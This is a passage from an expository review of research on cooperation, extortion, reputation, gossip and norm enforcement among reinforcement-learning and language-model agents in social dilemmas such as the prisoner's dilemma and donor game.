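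Learning-aware agents trained only with each other defected, because none of them could watch a partner learn and discover that reciprocity changes the partner's behavior. In a mixed group, constant defection by everyone was no longer an equilibrium. Games against naive learners moved agents from defection towards extortion, and games against other learning-aware agents moved them from extortion towards cooperation.

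The same account explains why LOLA agents learn to cooperate when they look a few steps ahead but not when they look 20 steps ahead. With a few steps, each agent's model of its partner stays close to the real partner, which is also trying to extort. With 20 steps, each agent models a partner that has become pliable, so both attempt extortion and earn little. When Meulemans and colleagues paired one of these 20-step agents with a new naive learner, the agent extorted it.

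The agents' learning rule also mattered. Agents that Meulemans and colleagues trained with the M-FOS rule all defected, whereas agents trained with their corrected version cooperated. A naive learner updates from a batch of games, so any one action has only a small effect on what it learns. M-FOS gives the current game too much weight relative to later ones, so the signal about how an action influences the naive learner gets lost.

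They then tried a simplified version of the game Clean Up, in which two agents collect apples that grow only if someone cleans a nearby river. An agent can also freeze its rival for a few steps. Learning-aware agents got naive partners to do more of the cleaning and to freeze them less often. Although the work was divided unequally, the naive agents earned more than they did alongside agents trained by other methods.

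### Cooperation among agents that learn in context

Meulemans and colleagues needed separate naive and learning-aware agents. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) combined both roles in one agent. Each agent adapted to its partner in context during a game, much as a naive learner would, while slower updates to its weights shaped how its partners adapted.

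The agents played a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Each payoff was 1 lower than in the warning game, so mutual cooperation gave each agent 1 and mutual defection gave 0. A learning agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy. Each fixed strategy had five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The agents received no labels identifying their opponents, so they had to infer whom they faced from the interaction history.

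Inferring the partner's strategy matters because the best response differs between random partners. In a long game against a partner that looks only at the agent's last move, the agent does better by cooperating if the partner's probability of cooperating is more than one half higher after the agent cooperates than after it defects. If those two probabilities are random, this happens one time in eight. An agent should therefore defect against most random partners, but recognise and cooperate with the few that reciprocate this strongly.

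Weis and colleagues trained agents with two methods. The first, advantage actor-critic (A2C), is a standard form of reinforcement learning. The second, predictive policy improvement, trains a small neural network to predict the course of a game. Before each move, the agent uses the network to simulate the next 15 rounds after cooperating and after defecting, then becomes more likely to choose the action with the better predicted payoff. The network later learns from the resulting games. With both methods, agents in the mixed pool settled into cooperating with each other across ten runs with different random starting points.

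To find out why, Weis and colleagues separated the process into steps.

1. **In-context adaptation.** They trained an agent only against random fixed strategies. Within a single game, it learned to identify its partner and move to the best response.
2. **Exploitability.** They froze that agent's weights and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort it, using the frozen agent's own adaptation to push it into unfair cooperation.
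3. **Mutual pressure.** They took two agents that had learned to extort and trained them against each other. Each pushed the other to cooperate more within a game, and weight learning then made the change permanent.
4. **The mixed pool.** Random partners kept the agents adaptable, and therefore exploitable, while games between learning agents turned attempts at extortion into cooperation.

Two ablations, versions of the experiment with one component removed, support this explanation. In one, the learning agents never played against the random fixed strategies, and they ended up defecting against each other. They had no reason to learn to adapt to different partners, so no agent could gain by shaping them. For predictive policy improvement, this version also replaced the initial training games with random moves, so the missing partners may not be the only cause of the defection.

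The other ablation kept the mixed pool but told each agent whom it faced, giving it either the exact probabilities of a fixed strategy or a flag marking another learning agent. These agents also ended in mutual defection. An agent with this information can learn separate behaviour for other learners and no longer has to use the history to choose its response. Its partner then has no in-context adaptation to exploit, so both learn to defect, as independent learners do.

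In step 2, the A2C extorter earned about 1.25 per round, more than it would have earned from mutual cooperation. The extorter trained by predictive policy improvement earned about 0.9, slightly less than from mutual cooperation, because it took a larger share than its opponent but of a smaller total. Weis and colleagues also describe the A2C agent's play as irregular, which suggests that it found a weakness specific to its opponent instead of a general extortion strategy.

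### Why learning extorters stop extorting

Two fixed extorters drive each other to mutual defection, but two extorters that learn can reach full cooperation. An extorter has to reciprocate most of its partner's cooperation, or the partner would have no reason to cooperate. If the partner is also an extorter and can learn, this reciprocation gives it a reason to become fair.

Suppose A and B both open with a warning, return 80% of warnings and never cooperate after a defection. If there is a 90% chance of another meeting after each round, their average payoffs per round, with each round weighted by the chance that the game reaches it, are as follows.

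| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Both repay 80% | 1.36 | 1.36 |
| A repays everything, B repays 80% | 1.44 | 1.59 |
| Both repay everything | 2 | 2 |

A gains by returning all of B's cooperation, even though B gains more. B then gains by doing the same, which makes their payoffs equal without either agent needing any concern for fairness. If B could not learn, A would do better still by cooperating unconditionally, but B would dominate, earning 2.18 to A's 1.64.

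Learners can also become too forgiving, as independent learners sometimes do. This may have happened to the A2C agents in step 3, some of which moved towards cooperation and later fell back into defection, depending on the random seed. Random partners in the mixed pool may have helped prevent this, since unconditional cooperation is usually a poor response to them.

### How far does this protect an agent from domination?

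Weis and colleagues provide good evidence that mutual exploitability can produce cooperation without any built-in preference for it. They tested this with small networks in one two-player game with two actions. The learners had the same payoffs and training, and neither could replace the other. Under such conditions, the two can hurt each other about equally.

An experiment with people shows how much that balance matters. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski (2016) had one central player play separate prisoner's dilemmas with two others over 60 rounds. In some groups, the central player could swap one partner for a waiting substitute every ten rounds. The researchers classified central players as extorters if they cooperated clearly less than their partners but still made cooperation profitable for them.

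| | Groups without replacement | Groups with replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Central players who became extorters | 1 of 17 | 13 of 29 |

When central players could replace their partners, extorters earned 27.1 cents per interaction and their partners earned 16.1. In the other groups with replacement, both sides earned 22.1 cents. A few partners resisted extortion, but the extorters usually soon replaced them. Resisting works by making the extorter lose money, and an extorter who can replace the partner loses much less. Still, more than half of the central players chose not to extort their partners. An AI agent that can easily switch suppliers has similar power over a supplier that depends on it.

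Extorters may also benefit from making their strategy visible. *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* reports on an asymmetric game in which some participants could see how likely their partner was to cooperate. Extorters that cooperated often enough induced more cooperation in this case than when participants saw only the outcomes. Publishing an agent's decision rule might seem to build trust, but it could equally make an unfair demand more credible.

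The most serious limit is that a partner that does not adapt to learners can still exploit them, as step 2 of Weis and colleagues' experiment shows. Their explanation of the mixed pool also depends on this, because agents are under pressure to cooperate only while they can be exploited. Many deployed agents resemble the frozen agent in step 2, since they adapt to their context while their weights stay the same. A competitor with a copy of such an agent could train against it for thousands of games before meeting the deployed version. Freezing an agent from the mixed pool and training a new partner against it would show how much the pool had protected it.

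An unbending agent can make an extorter that learns play fairly, but it loses payoff when its partner never changes, and it misses the best response to harmless partners with fixed habits. A reasonable compromise is to hold out for a limited time and watch whether the partner's behaviour improves. Chen and Fu found that unbending players could adapt quickly and still enforce fairness if they kept some of their resistance.

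### What is known about language models

There is little direct evidence on whether language-model agents give in to extortion. None of the fixed opponents in Affonso's cooperation games was an extorter. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) reports that language models matched or beat the best of 240 classical strategies. The models cooperated first, retaliated, forgave and adjusted quickly when an opponent changed its strategy during the game. Retaliation should discourage extortion, but an extorter also needs an opponent that adjusts quickly to its behavior.

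In the closest 2026 test, Jung and colleagues' experiment with anonymous partners, a reasoning model cooperated far less with extortionate partners than with generous ones. If those partners' strategies were fixed, the model was resisting extortion, as people do, and may have lowered its own payoff by doing so. The experiment doesn't show whether its resistance would have made a learning partner fairer.

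GPT-4 never cooperates again after a partner defects, which would also defeat extortion, but with a large loss to both players. An extorter with χ = 2 defects on a cooperative partner one time in five, so GPT-4 would stop cooperating after about five rounds on average, leaving both players with a payoff of 1. It would also stop cooperating with a fair partner that defected once by mistake.

An agent needs many rounds to tell an extorter from a fair partner that makes mistakes. Suppose agent B cooperates in every round of a ten-round game. An extorter that defects 20% of the time will defect at least twice in 62% of such games, and a fair partner that defects by mistake 10% of the time will do so in 26%. After 100 rounds, the extorter will typically have defected about 20 times and the fair partner about 10, a difference that is much easier to see. An agent that remembers only its last few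 meetings may therefore never detect a patient extorter, and an operator who makes an agent more tolerant of errors also makes it easier to extort.

Better prediction may help, but only if the agent also predicts whether refusing to cooperate would change its opponent's strategy. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a prompting method called Social Chain-of-Thought, in which the model predicts its opponent's next move before choosing its own. Against an extorter with a fixed strategy, an accurate prediction of the next move only confirms that cooperating gives the model a higher payoff. Researchers could test whether a model looks further ahead by pairing it with a fixed extorter and with an adaptive one that lowers its demands when they stop working. A model that only follows its payoffs would give in to both, while a stubborn one would resist both. A model that could protect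 itself without losing too much payoff would resist the adaptive extorter until it became fair, and would stop resisting the fixed one once it was clear that its strategy would not change.

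## Can reputation sustain cooperation among strangers?

An agent can resist an extorter by withholding cooperation later, but only if the two meet again. In a large city, a delivery agent may warn another about a blocked passage and never meet that agent again. The warning can still benefit the sender if other agents find out and treat the sender better. Indirect reciprocity means helping those with a good reputation so that third parties will help you.

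### The donor game and image scoring

Researchers usually study indirect reciprocity with the donor game. Agents meet in random pairs of a donor and a recipient, and the donor can give up an amount *c* so that the recipient gains a larger amount *b*. For example, if the sender of a warning loses 1 and the receiver gains 2, the warning is a donation with *c* = 1 and *b* = 2. A donor that considers only the current meeting does not donate.

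In 1998 Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund proposed a reputation rule called image scoring. An agent's score rises when it helps and falls when it refuses, and donors help recipients whose score is high enough. Vallinder and Hughes (2024) explain in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* that this keeps out agents that never help if *qb* > *c*, where *b* is the benefit to the recipient, *c* is what the donor gives up to help, and *q* is the probability that a donor knows the recipient's score. This condition assumes that donors refuse only recipients they know to be bad.

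1. An agent that always helps pays *c* as a donor and gets *b* as a recipient, so it earns *b* − *c* over one turn in each role.
2. An agent that never helps pays nothing, but gets *b* only from donors that don't know its score. It earns (1 − *q*)*b*.
3. Helping earns more if *b* − *c* > (1 − *q*)*b*, which simplifies to *qb* > *c*.

With warnings, donors must therefore know reputations more than half the time for helping to earn more than defecting. If they know them 80% of the time, a helper earns 1 and a defector earns 0.4. If they know them only 40% of the time, the defector earns 1.2, more than the helper.

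Agents must also care enough about future payoffs. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* proves that when everyone can see every action and agents alternate between the two roles, cooperation can be an equilibrium if the discount factor δ is at least *c*/*b*. For warnings this threshold is one half, the same as for grim trigger between fixed partners, so a perfect public record can fully replace meeting the same partner again.

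### Unconditional helpers and the "leading eight"

Image scoring penalises the agents that enforce it. An agent that refuses to help a known defector loses score, and later donors may refuse to help it, so helping everyone is safer. Even if enforcers lost nothing, unconditional helpers would earn as much as enforcers while everybody cooperates, so their numbers could grow by chance. With warnings and *q* = 0.8, defectors earn more than helpers once unconditional helpers exceed 37.5% of the population.

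The remedy is to judge a refusal by the recipient's reputation. *Local reputation, local selection, and the leading eight norms* describes a search through 4,096 possible norms. Each norm has an assessment rule, which labels a donor good or bad based on the donor's previous label, the recipient's label and whether the donor helped. These three factors combine into eight cases, so there are 2⁸ = 256 assessment rules. Each norm also has an action rule, which determines whether the donor helps for each of the four combinations of labels, so there are 2⁴ = 16 action rules and 256 × 16 = 4,096 norms. Only eight norms, which researchers call the leading eight, sustained cooperation and resisted every alternative strategy, even with occasional errors.

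| What the donor does | Donor's new label |
|---|---|
| Helps a good recipient | good |
| Refuses a good recipient | bad |
| Refuses a bad recipient, while good itself | good |
| Helps a bad recipient, while good itself | depends on the norm |
| Helps a bad recipient, while bad itself | depends on the norm |
| Refuses a bad recipient, while bad itself | depends on the norm |

Each of the three open rows can take either value, which gives the eight norms. The third row solves the problem of unconditional helpers. As long as errors keep producing a few bad agents, an agent that refuses to help them avoids losing payoff and keeps its good reputation, so it earns more than an agent that helps everyone.

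These norms rely on everyone sharing the same public labels. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* discusses what happens when agents judge privately and sometimes make mistakes. For example, one mistake can damage the reputations of three agents that all followed the norm. Suppose A wrongly believes that C is bad and refuses to help it. B, which thinks C is good, now considers A bad and refuses to help A. D missed the first refusal and still thinks A is good, so D considers B bad.

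According to *Evolutionary stability of cooperation by the leading eight norms in indirect reciprocity* (2023), earlier theoretical work found that the Simple Standing norm can remain stable when agents judge each other privately and make errors, but that Stern Judging cannot. Under Stern Judging, a good agent that helps a bad one becomes bad, so when two observers disagree about a recipient, one of them will condemn the donor whatever it does. Under Simple Standing, the donor can keep its good reputation by helping. *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* proposes replacing the good or bad label with finer-grained scores, so that a single disputed act need not ruin a reputation.

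### Ten generations of language models

Vallinder and Hughes tested whether language models would develop norms of this kind without being told to. Each population had 12 agents running the same model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash or GPT-4o). Every agent started with 10 units and wrote itself a one-sentence strategy. Over 12 rounds, donors chose how much to give up, and recipients gained twice that amount. No two agents met twice, and none knew how long the game would last. The six richest agents then survived into the next generation, joined by six new agents who read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Each run lasted ten generations, and each model had five runs.

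Agents would finish with 10 units each if nobody donated, and with an average of 30,720 if every donor gave everything. Only the Claude populations reliably became more cooperative, with some runs averaging thousands of units, while GPT-4o populations stayed in the tens. By the tenth generation, one Claude agent's strategy was to start by giving 62% and to give less to recipients that had recently donated under 24%, while a GPT-4o agent's was to start by giving 6%.

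Cooperation developed in three of Claude's five runs. First-generation agents donated an average of 50%, 53% and 54% in those runs, compared with 44% and 47% in the two where it failed to develop. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a population may need a minimum level of initial generosity to avoid sliding into mutual defection. This is plausible, but five runs are weak evidence for a threshold, because even if initial generosity had no effect, the two failed runs would be the two least generous one time in ten.

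Donors saw what the recipient had given in the previous round, what the agent that received this gift had given in the round before, and so on for up to three steps. When Vallinder and Hughes cut this history to one step, cooperation among Claude agents increased less, and Gemini's small improvement disappeared. This fits the theory of the leading eight, since a donor that sees only a small gift can't tell whether the recipient was stingy or was withholding help from an agent that deserved to be refused. But donors also learn more from a longer history about how generous the population is, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

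In another version, donors could spend some of their own units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. Average resources rose for Claude, changed little for GPT-4o and fell sharply for Gemini. Gemini agents punished in 14.29% of encounters, GPT-4o agents in 1.65% and Claude agents in only 0.06%, or about four of the roughly 7,200 encounters across five runs. So few punishments can hardly have raised Claude's resources directly. The threat of punishment may have done so, or the difference may be due to chance, since Claude's results varied widely between runs.

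### Gossip instead of a record

In these experiments, the program gave donors an accurate history. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* replaced it with public messages from the agents. After each donation decision, the recipient sent a message about the donor in one of five tones, ranging from praise to criticism. The agents ran on eight models and pursued only their own payoff, and no pair met twice.

Without gossip, six of the eight models never donated, while GPT-4o Mini donated 36% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 8%. With gossip, cooperation ranged from 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 100% for DeepSeek-V3.1 in its reasoning mode. The effect is large, but each agent acted as donor only four times, too few to show whether cooperation would last. When agents knew the game would end after a fixed number of rounds, the reasoning models mostly defected despite the gossip, as backward induction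 predicts, but some chat models kept cooperating.

Gossip also worked despite some lying. The researchers added two attackers that always defected, praised each other and falsely accused everyone else. With most models, the honest agents still earned more than the attackers, because they checked the gossip against their own experience and stopped helping agents that kept defecting.

Cooperation dropped sharply when a single digit, 0 or 1, replaced the messages, unless the agents had been told which digit meant good. Unlike a written message, a digit has meaning only if the agents already share a convention. Several models did worse than with messages even when they knew the code.

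### Reputation against other mechanisms

Reputation is only one way to make cooperation pay. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared it with repetition, mediation and contracts. They used six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. Each model's instructions were to maximise its own points, and together the models made more than 50,000 decisions in four social dilemmas:

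- **Prisoner's dilemma.** The payoffs are those of the warning game.
- **Traveller's dilemma.** Two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, both earn that number. Otherwise, the player with the lower number earns it plus 2, and the other earns it minus 2. Each player gains by slightly undercutting the other, until both name 2.
- **Public goods game.** Three players each decide whether to put 1 unit into a pool, which grows by half before they share it equally.
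- **Trust game.** One player decides whether to invest more with a second player, who decides whether to share the returns.

With no mechanism in place, the recent models almost always defected, whether or not they used reasoning. GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time in three of the games and about 20% of the time in the public goods game.

Under repetition, the same players had an 80% chance of meeting again after each round and saw their last three rounds. Under reputation, partners changed every round. In one design, each agent saw its partner's recent rounds. In a more detailed design, it also saw the recent rounds of that partner's earlier partners, of their partners, and so on.

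Mediation lets players hand their decisions to a program whose plan everyone can read. In the warning game, a mediator might cooperate for both agents if both delegate, but defect for an agent that delegates alone. If B delegates, A earns 2 by delegating too and at most 1 by choosing its own move. If B doesn't delegate, the mediator defects for A, so A loses nothing by delegating.

A contract changes the payoffs through payments between the players. Suppose A and B each agree to pay the other 2 for cooperating. If both cooperate, the payments cancel out and each earns 2. If only A cooperates, A earns 0 + 2 = 2 and B earns 3 − 2 = 1. Each player now earns 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever the other does. With both mechanisms, the models proposed the mediators or contracts and voted on which to use.

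The table shows average payoffs on a scale where 0 means that everyone defects and 1 means that everyone cooperates.

| | Equal mix of models | After selection for payoff |
|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | not calculated |
| Reputation, detailed record | 0.23 | not calculated |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

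Tewolde and colleagues proved that, in theory, all four mechanisms can sustain in equilibrium any outcome that is better for every player than an equilibrium of the original game. Repetition and reputation also require a high enough chance of another round. As in the folk theorem, the proof uses the threat of returning to the worse equilibrium. In the reputation version, an agent is labeled bad only if it departs from cooperation when all its partners are labeled good. To work out these labels, agents need the detailed record, with no limit on its length. For shorter or simpler records, the theorem guarantees only a weaker equilibrium, in which carrying out the threat may not be in an agent's interest.

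The experiment's settings gave agents enough reason to cooperate. An agent that defects in the prisoner's dilemma gains 1, but partners that can see three rounds back can punish it for three rounds. With an 80% chance of each further round, it loses an average of 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 = 1.95. However, universal defection is also an equilibrium under every mechanism.

To simulate selection, Tewolde and colleagues let each model's share of the population grow or shrink over 1,000 steps according to the points it earned. Without a mechanism, this eliminated GPT-4o, the only model that sometimes cooperated. With repetition, mediation or contracts, it favoured models that cooperated with each other, and average payoffs rose almost to the maximum. This is encouraging for platforms whose users keep switching to whichever agent earns most. But the simulated population contained only six existing models,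 none trained to exploit the others.

Payoffs can also be unequal when the average is high. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point each model would have earned if everyone had defected, while Qwen averaged 1.78. Claude's results varied greatly between repetitions, and Tewolde and colleagues describe the model as sometimes "overly nice". Its losses usually disappeared once selection had reduced the share of models that exploited it.

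### Why did more history lower cooperation?

Scores were lower with the detailed record than with the simple one in all four games, but the trust game accounted for almost two-thirds of the difference. In the prisoner's dilemma, the effect depended on the settings. The next table shows the cooperation rates implied by the average payoffs.

| Rounds of history shown | Partner's record only | Detailed record |
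|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49% | 54% |
| 3 | 41% | 36% |
| 4 | 42% | 41% |

Showing two rounds of either record produced the most cooperation. Making another round less likely also tended to raise cooperation, the opposite of what the theory predicts. Each setting had only three repetitions, so small differences mean little, but incentives alone clearly do not explain the results.

In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde offers two explanations. First, a contract states how it changes the payoffs, whereas a reputation system leaves each agent to interpret a history, predict its partner's behavior and decide how to respond. The models mentioned uncertainty about other players in 58% of their explanations under reputation, far more than under any other mechanism. Second, the models had no way to agree on a norm for reading the histories, so a refusal that one model meant as justified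 could look like defection to another.

Longer histories may also reduce cooperation if agents insist that their partners have a spotless record. An agent that cooperates 80% of the time has a 64% chance of a spotless record over two rounds, but only a 41% chance over four. The models did react strongly to defection, defecting 80% to 100% of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round.

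Vallinder and Hughes found instead that a longer history helped their agents cooperate. One possible reason is that every agent in their populations ran on the same model and new agents read the survivors' strategies, so a population could gradually develop a common way of interpreting the record. Tewolde and colleagues mixed six models and gave them no chance to develop one. If this explanation is right, adding a shared norm to the prompt should make the detailed record more useful, which would be easy to test.

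### Learning a reputation rule from payoffs

Language models start with ideas about reputation from human text. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) distinguishes whether gossip can coordinate agents that are already capable from whether learners can discover reputation-based cooperation from scratch. *Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the second question with a method called COOPER.

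Each of ten learning agents keeps a private score between −1 and 1 for every agent, starting at 0. Before a game, one part of its network combines its scores with those of its neighbours, which serves as gossip. The agent then chooses an action, and another part of the network adjusts the agent's score for its partner based on their last two games together. Training changes all parts of the network to raise the agent's own payoff, so nobody tells the agents which actions are good. But the method adds an incentive to keep scores close to the neighbours' average, which makes a shared norm easier to reach than with payoffs alone.

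COOPER agents learned to cooperate on several kinds of network, while ordinary reinforcement learners in the same game ended up defecting. Cooperation fell considerably without gossip, and it never developed without the adjustment after each game, because the gossip was then unrelated to what agents had done.

The norms they learned look nothing like the leading eight. When every agent could gossip with every other, agents tended to defect against partners they had previously cooperated with and to cooperate with those they had defected against. On a network with a few well-connected hubs, the hubs learned a similar pattern. Agents with few connections cooperated in almost all cases, except after mutual cooperation, when they cooperated only some of the time. Such norms could cause trouble outside the group, since agents would often defect against outsiders that cooperated.

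A single COOPER agent could also lead an existing population to cooperate. Song and colleagues placed one at a hub among agents that defected unless their partner's score exceeded 0.5. It kept cooperating until its own score passed that threshold, then gave good scores to the agents that cooperated in return. As these scores spread through gossip, the other agents began cooperating among themselves. In a mixed population, the COOPER agent cooperated slightly less with unconditional helpers than with agents that took reputation into account. It didn't exploit the helpers more because defecting on them every time would have damaged its own reputation.

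### Watching other agents' games

Agents can also learn about strangers without gossip, by sometimes watching them play. In *Learning to Cooperate with Minimal Observability*, Leung, Turrini and colleagues (2026) studied 30 Q-learners that chose their own partners for a prisoner's dilemma. Each agent remembered only the last action it had seen from each of the others.

In experiments by Leung and colleagues, exploitation became the most common outcome when agents learned about each other only from games they played themselves. Mutual cooperation stayed below 20%, though it reached just over 40% if both members of a pair updated their choice of partner after a game. When one randomly chosen agent watched each game, mutual cooperation rose above 90% and stayed there. With 50 agents it fell to about 85%, but adding a second observer brought it back above 90%.

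Observation worked partly by making agents more willing to try new partners. They chose an average of 4.26 different partners per episode with observers, compared with 1.5 without. Tit-for-tat players could then find cooperative partners, and their refusal to cooperate with known defectors made defection unprofitable. Unconditional cooperators were again a weakness. When Leung and colleagues made the agents experiment more often, more of them cooperated unconditionally, and mutual cooperation stayed below 80%.

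These agents cooperated without any rule for justified refusals, perhaps because they could choose their partners. An agent that avoids a defector by playing with someone else does not have to defect, so its record stays clean. A platform that lets agents choose their partners may therefore need a simpler reputation system than one that assigns partners.

### What does reputation need in order to work?

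The image-scoring condition assumes that no helper ever gets a bad reputation. Suppose an agent gets a bad reputation with probability *q* if it refuses to help and with probability *f* if it helps, through error, lies or disagreement about the norm. Helping then raises its chance of receiving help later by *q* − *f*, so helping is worthwhile only if *b*(*q* − *f*) > *c*. With warnings, if the population identifies 80% of defectors, helping is worthwhile only if fewer than 30% of helpers are wrongly condemned.

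A reputation system therefore needs a shared standard as well as enough information. If half the agents read the digit 1 as good and the other half read it as bad, helping and refusing lead to a bad name equally often, so agents have no reputational reason to help. Adding observers raises *q*, but it may raise *f* just as much if they judge by conflicting norms.

Reputation also depends on agents keeping the same identity. A defector that can return under a new name escapes its record, unless other agents treat newcomers with caution. The models in CoopEval instead cooperated more with partners that had no history than with partners that had just cooperated. Partners had no history only in the first round, so this may partly reflect a decline in cooperation after that round. But if models behave the same way on a platform where new accounts are easy to create, an agent could do better by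 repeatedly replacing its account than by building a good reputation.

Finally, whoever reports on an agent has power over it. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, only the recipient observed the donor's decision, so a recipient could in principle demand more than the norm requires and threaten to send a bad report if the donor refused, even if the two would never meet again. A randomly chosen observer, like the one Leung and colleagues added, would make this threat less effective because the observer could contradict a false report.

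## How do agents come to punish those who break a norm?

An agent that refuses to help a partner with a bad reputation saves the effort of helping. Active punishment takes effort, but everyone who gains from the norm shares the benefit.

Suppose 20 delivery agents have a norm against parking in the narrow passage. An agent that parks there gains 3 points, and each of the other 19 loses 1. Any agent that sees the offence can punish the offender by blocking it in for a while, but the punisher loses 2 points and the offender loses 9.

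1. Parking pays unless the chance of punishment is above one third, since a third of 9 is 3.
2. If one punishment prevents one later offence, the punisher pays 2 to save itself 1. The 18 bystanders save 1 each and pay nothing.
3. If it prevents five offences, the punisher ends up 3 ahead, but it would have been 5 ahead if another agent had done the punishing.

Each agent therefore prefers that others punish. This is the second-order free-rider problem, in which agents that obey the norm still free-ride on those that enforce it. Because agents that never punish earn more than those that do, learning or selection tends to make punishment rarer, until the chance of being punished falls below a third and parking is worthwhile again.

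### Punishing those who don't punish

The payoffs above come from a simulation that Robert Axelrod published in 1986. Each agent had two traits: boldness, which set how readily it broke the norm when others might see, and vengefulness, its probability of punishing an offence it saw. Agents that scored well left more copies of themselves.

Axelrod then added a metanorm, under which agents also punish those who fail to punish. An agent that ignores an offence still saves 2 points, but now risks losing 9. Punishing is better once the chance of being punished for ignoring an offence exceeds two ninths, or about 22%.

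Punishing inaction also lowers the punisher's payoff by 2, so the same problem may seem to arise again. Axelrod avoided it by assuming that a single trait, vengefulness, governed both kinds of punishment, so no agent could punish offenders while ignoring those who let offenders off. A software agent with separate settings for the two could do that, and it would avoid the loss from punishing inaction.

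Matthews (2015), in *Evolution of Norms*, re-implemented the model. Without the metanorm, the simulation usually settled on low boldness and moderate vengefulness, and rarely ended with everyone breaking the norm. With the metanorm, vengefulness reached a high level faster and more predictably. But running such a simulation for longer, or changing its parameters slightly, can produce the opposite results, so the model is better evidence that metanorms can work than that they usually do.

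### Practice on a pointless rule

Axelrod's agents could punish just by choosing to, but a reinforcement learner that starts from scratch must first learn to recognise an offender, chase it and hit it. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied how agents learn to do this in *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2021), published in final form as *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022).

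Eight agents gathered coloured berries worth 4 points each. One of the 24 colours was poisonous, and 100 steps after eating it, an agent began to get only 1 point per berry. By then it had usually eaten other berries too, so it was hard to learn which colour was poisonous.

In some populations the poisonous berry was taboo. An agent that ate it changed colour, which the other agents could see but the offender could not. Any agent could fire a beam that took 20 points from the shooter and 35 from the target. If the target was a marked offender, the shooter also received 35, for a net gain of 15. A third set of populations had the same taboo plus another on a harmless berry.

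Agents never learned to avoid the poison without a taboo. When there was a taboo, they became better at punishing before they began to avoid the forbidden berry. When a pointless taboo was added, they learned to avoid the poison faster and spent less time poisoned.

Köster and colleagues attribute this to a difference between enforcing and obeying. Chasing and hitting an offender takes the same skill whatever the offence, but an agent has to learn separately which berries to avoid. The harmless taboo produced more offenders early on, so agents got more practice at punishing. They then punished later offences more quickly and reliably, which made it easier to learn the taboos by trial and error.

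To check this, the researchers placed single agents in an empty room with one berry or one marked agent. Agents trained with both taboos learned faster to punish the marked agent and to avoid the poison. Populations that punished more early in training also spent less time poisoned later, although the correlation was clear only with one taboo (−0.79) and weaker with two (−0.5). These correlations are inconclusive because a population that learns quickly in general would do well at both tasks.

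Under the pointless rule, agents missed out on food by avoiding a harmless berry, and each successful punishment lost the group 20 points overall. The group's total reward was higher with this extra taboo only in the middle of training, and the difference was significant in two of ten periods after correction for multiple comparisons. An earlier version of the study, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), found that the benefit tended to be larger with more agents or when the poison was harder to identify, though it did not rise steadily. Some populations with only the useful taboo also relapsed into shooting innocent agents, which lost the group 55 points each time, while populations with both taboos did not relapse.

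The experiment does not address the second-order problem, because punishing an offender earned almost as much as eating four berries. It explains how agents become good at enforcing a norm once they have a reason to. The program also set which berries were taboo, so the agents could not develop a norm of their own.

### Learning what the group disapproves of

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) let the agents' own behaviour determine what counted as an offence.

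1. A public record lists every occasion on which one agent could have punished another, what the potential punisher saw, and whether it punished. Holding back counts as approval.
2. From this record, each agent trains its own classifier, a network that predicts whether the group would punish what the agent is looking at.
3. The agent gets a small internal bonus for punishing when its classifier predicts disapproval, and a penalty twice as large for punishing when it does not.

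In one game, agents could replant patches with red, green or blue berries, and a colour ripened faster the more patches it covered. Half the agents got double reward from red berries and half from green, and none favoured blue. Agents took on the colour they had last planted and could turn grey after eating, so everyone could see who was planting what and who was probably free-riding.

The table simplifies the payoffs by leaving out the time agents spend planting and punishing. A berry is worth 2 to an agent if it is the agent's favourite colour and 1 otherwise. Patches ripen in proportion to their colour's share.

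| | All red | All green | All blue | A third of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that prefers red | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.44 |
| Agent that prefers green | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.44 |

Agents with the classifier usually settled on a colour, which ordinary learners struggled to do. They also earned more, even after subtracting the losses from punishment. They fired about as often as ordinary learners in this game, so the improvement came from whom they targeted.

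Some groups settled on blue. If agents happened to plant blue early on and punished free-riders, their classifiers learned to approve of blue planting, and the bonus for agreeing with the group reinforced that approval. All blue is far better for everyone than a mixture, so punishing agents that plant other colors protects a real benefit. But all red would double the payoff of half the agents without lowering the others' payoffs. No single agent can bring that about, because planting red turns it red and exposes it to punishment. Even a coordinated switch would lower payoffs at first. With half the patches red and half blue, an agent that prefers red would earn 0.75.

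Vinitsky and colleagues had to stop training the classifiers after an early phase. When training continued, rewards rose and then fell back. One possible reason is that once a norm is well enforced, nobody commits the offence, so the classifiers get no new examples of it and may lose what they had learned about the group's disapproval. Agents that learned only from punishments they had witnessed did better than ordinary learners, but not as well as those with the full public record.

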